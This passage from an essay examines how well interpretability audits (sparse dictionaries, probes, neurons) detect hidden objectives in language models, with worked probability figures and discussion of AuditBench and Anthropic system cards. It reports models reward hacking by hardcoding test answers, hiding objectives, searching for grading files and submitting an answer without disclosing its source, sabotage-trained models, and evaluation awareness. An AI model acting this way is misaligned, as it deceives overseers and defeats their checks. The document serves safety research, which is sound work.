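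In another case, the dictionary had a useful latent but the agent didn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A latent for the input and output formats of programming contests was active, yet the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

The agent saw only latents that were active on 50 generic prompts. A latent for a behaviour that appears in unusual situations might never activate on those prompts, so the agent could miss it even if it is in the dictionary.

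### What a clean audit is worth

An audit can therefore miss an objective because the dictionary lacks the relevant concept or because the auditors overlook a concept it contains. A calculation with made-up figures shows how much evidence a clean result provides when either can happen.

Suppose auditors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Their dictionary covers 60% of the relevant concepts, and they spot a covered concept 80% of the time. They never report a hidden objective in a model that doesn't have one. If the model does have a hidden objective, they have a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance of finding it.

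Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the auditors miss 52 of them. The other 900 models also pass, so a model that passes has a 52/952 chance, or about 5.5%, of having a hidden objective. If the auditors also wrongly flagged a fifth of the models without a hidden objective, that chance would rise to 6.7%.

More dictionaries help only if they have different gaps. If three dictionaries each lack 40% of concepts and their gaps are independent, the chance that all three lack a given concept is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Together they cover 93.6% of concepts, and the auditors find about 75% of objectives.

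| Dictionaries (illustrative figures) | Hidden objectives found | Suspicion after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 5.5% |
| Three with the same gaps | 48% | 5.5% |
| Three with independent gaps | 75% | 2.7% |
| One with no gaps | 80% | 2.2% |

The table assumes that auditors who overlook a concept in one dictionary would overlook it in all of them. If they had a fresh chance to notice it in each dictionary, three dictionaries would lower the suspicion to 4.3% if all three had the same gaps, and to 1.5% if their gaps were independent.

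Dictionaries trained from different random seeds probably fall in between, since their gaps partly differ, but they all tend to miss very rare concepts. The last row of the table shows that better coverage has a limited benefit. To get from 10% to 1%, an audit would have to find about 91% of hidden objectives, which is impossible if auditors overlook a fifth of those they could see.

*AuditBench* provides some real detection rates to put into the same formula. If we treat a failed run as a clean audit, the best tool's 58.0% lowers a 10% suspicion to 4.5%. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so a clean audit would lower the suspicion only to 8.0%. (An agent that always makes ten guesses never declares a model innocent, so the comparison is rough.)

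### Checking for gaps

Auditors could measure a dictionary's coverage instead of assuming it, by planting known concepts in copies of the model and counting how many get a usable latent. A precise estimate takes many planted concepts. If 12 out of 20 had latents, the 95% confidence interval for coverage would run from about 36% to 81%, and the suspicion after a clean audit in the example above could be between 3.8% and 7.3%. With 120 out of 200, that range would narrow to between 4.9% and 6.0%.

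Planted concepts may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model, while a problem that arises on its own might be more spread out. Measured coverage would also be too high if the dictionary's training text included the planted documents, because that text would contain nothing similar for a real objective.

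Auditors can also inspect the reconstruction error. If the model encodes a concept and the dictionary can't represent it, part of the concept's direction stays in the error. The average error barely reflects rare concepts, so auditors should compare errors on suspicious and ordinary inputs. A consistent difference would suggest that something is missing, but wouldn't show what.

Probes on raw activations, which beat dictionaries at detecting harmful intent, avoid the dictionary's gaps altogether, but only for concepts that auditors already suspect.

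Behavioural tests don't require knowing how the network stores a concept. Of these four checks, only they can reveal that the network never encoded a concept. Suppose a medical model can't tell apart two drugs with similar names. Its activations contain no trace of the difference, so neither does the reconstruction error. A probe would fail too, though a failed probe proves little by itself. Asking about each drug would reveal the problem, because the model would give the same advice for both.

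Even this test doesn't prove that the concept is absent from the network, because the model might encode the difference and ignore it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A probe is therefore still worth trying after a behavioural failure, and if it succeeds, the network does encode the concept.

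A goal that the network doesn't represent can't guide its actions, so missing representations matter less for hidden objectives than for accidents. If a model doesn't represent that a command will delete other people's files, it could run the command without activating any latent for wrongdoing.

### Discovery and absence

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that dictionaries are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Most of the disappointing results come from tasks that involve a concept researchers specified in advance, such as detecting it in a text or making a model talk about it. In the more successful tasks, researchers don't know the concept beforehand.

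One study trained a dictionary on representations of news headlines to find concepts that predict how much engagement the headlines get. It picked the latents that best predicted engagement and turned their descriptions into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from methods without a dictionary, and human raters found them more helpful.

An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it only to suggest a concept, because they can then label the texts for that concept themselves and test the hypothesis without the latent. This check cannot catch a concept that the dictionary never suggests. Dictionaries are therefore useful for finding leads, but they are not reliable proof that a concept is absent.

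Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, which would make the ability to discover unknown ones less important. Others may find the distinction between discovering concepts and working with known ones too sharp, since dictionaries have recently done better on some tasks with known concepts.

*AuditBench* is a harder problem for their view. Its agents had to discover an unknown behaviour, and dictionaries still helped very little. This was partly because the agents didn't always follow up good leads. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that dictionaries can have "unpredictable coverage gaps" and can describe activations only in terms of a fixed set of latents.

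### Audits of new models in 2026

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it tried using dictionaries to investigate the model's behaviour. It also tried a language model that describes activations in words, as one half of a natural language autoencoder does.

Anthropic used a dictionary on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview. It chose latents for a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and added others it noticed during the investigation. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most concerning ones. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched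 for files that showed how its work would be graded.

This method can't flag a concept that has no latent. Anthropic trained the dictionary on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, roughly the depth where the hidden objective was hard to see in Haiku 3.5. The two models may differ, but testing more than one layer would be worthwhile.

Anthropic also treated the absence of worrying active latents as evidence. An early version of Mythos Preview was not supposed to look at database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without admitting where it came from. Because no worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, Anthropic concluded that the overly broad search was probably an accident.

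That conclusion is more convincing than a clean result from an untested dictionary. Latents for cheating became strongly active in the same transcript once the answer appeared, so the dictionary could represent some of the relevant concepts. It might still lack a latent for planning to cheat, or have one that didn't respond to this form of planning.

Anthropic has also tested its whole audit process, in which a person works with an automated agent. In January 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues) reported that this process caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless models. The sample is small, and an audit that finds only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding their behaviour, unlike the models in *AuditBench*.

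For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored what the tools revealed on a scale from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model seemed to recognise a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The lowest score means only that the tools showed no sign of such awareness and, as with any negative finding, they could have missed it.

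Evaluation awareness also weakens behavioural tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Proving by inspection that a model lacks a concept would require a nearly complete account of how the model works internally. Two major interpretability teams have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had shifted from breaking models down into understandable parts to monitoring them and investigating specific misbehaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

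### The return to individual neurons

Some researchers now propose reading the network's own neurons instead of using a dictionary. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as dictionary features.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reached similar conclusions that autumn. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons generally have short descriptions and behave predictably.

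Two researchers at Anthropic followed in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, answer three common objections to studying neurons:

- A neuron may activate on unrelated inputs, but it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- Concepts may seem to be represented differently from layer to layer, but a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
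- A fact may be spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to it.

Neurons are attractive for audits because they are already part of the network. They need no separate training, so there are no dead latents, and no concept can be missing because a dictionary failed to learn it. Neurons account for everything their layers add to the model's activations, but attention layers also add information.

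In Part 2, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours when Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, which auditors may not have if the behaviour developed gradually during the original training.

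Auditors can still overlook what a neuron does. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it concerns something unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's automated description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. An auditor who searched the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron, even though the list of descriptions is complete.
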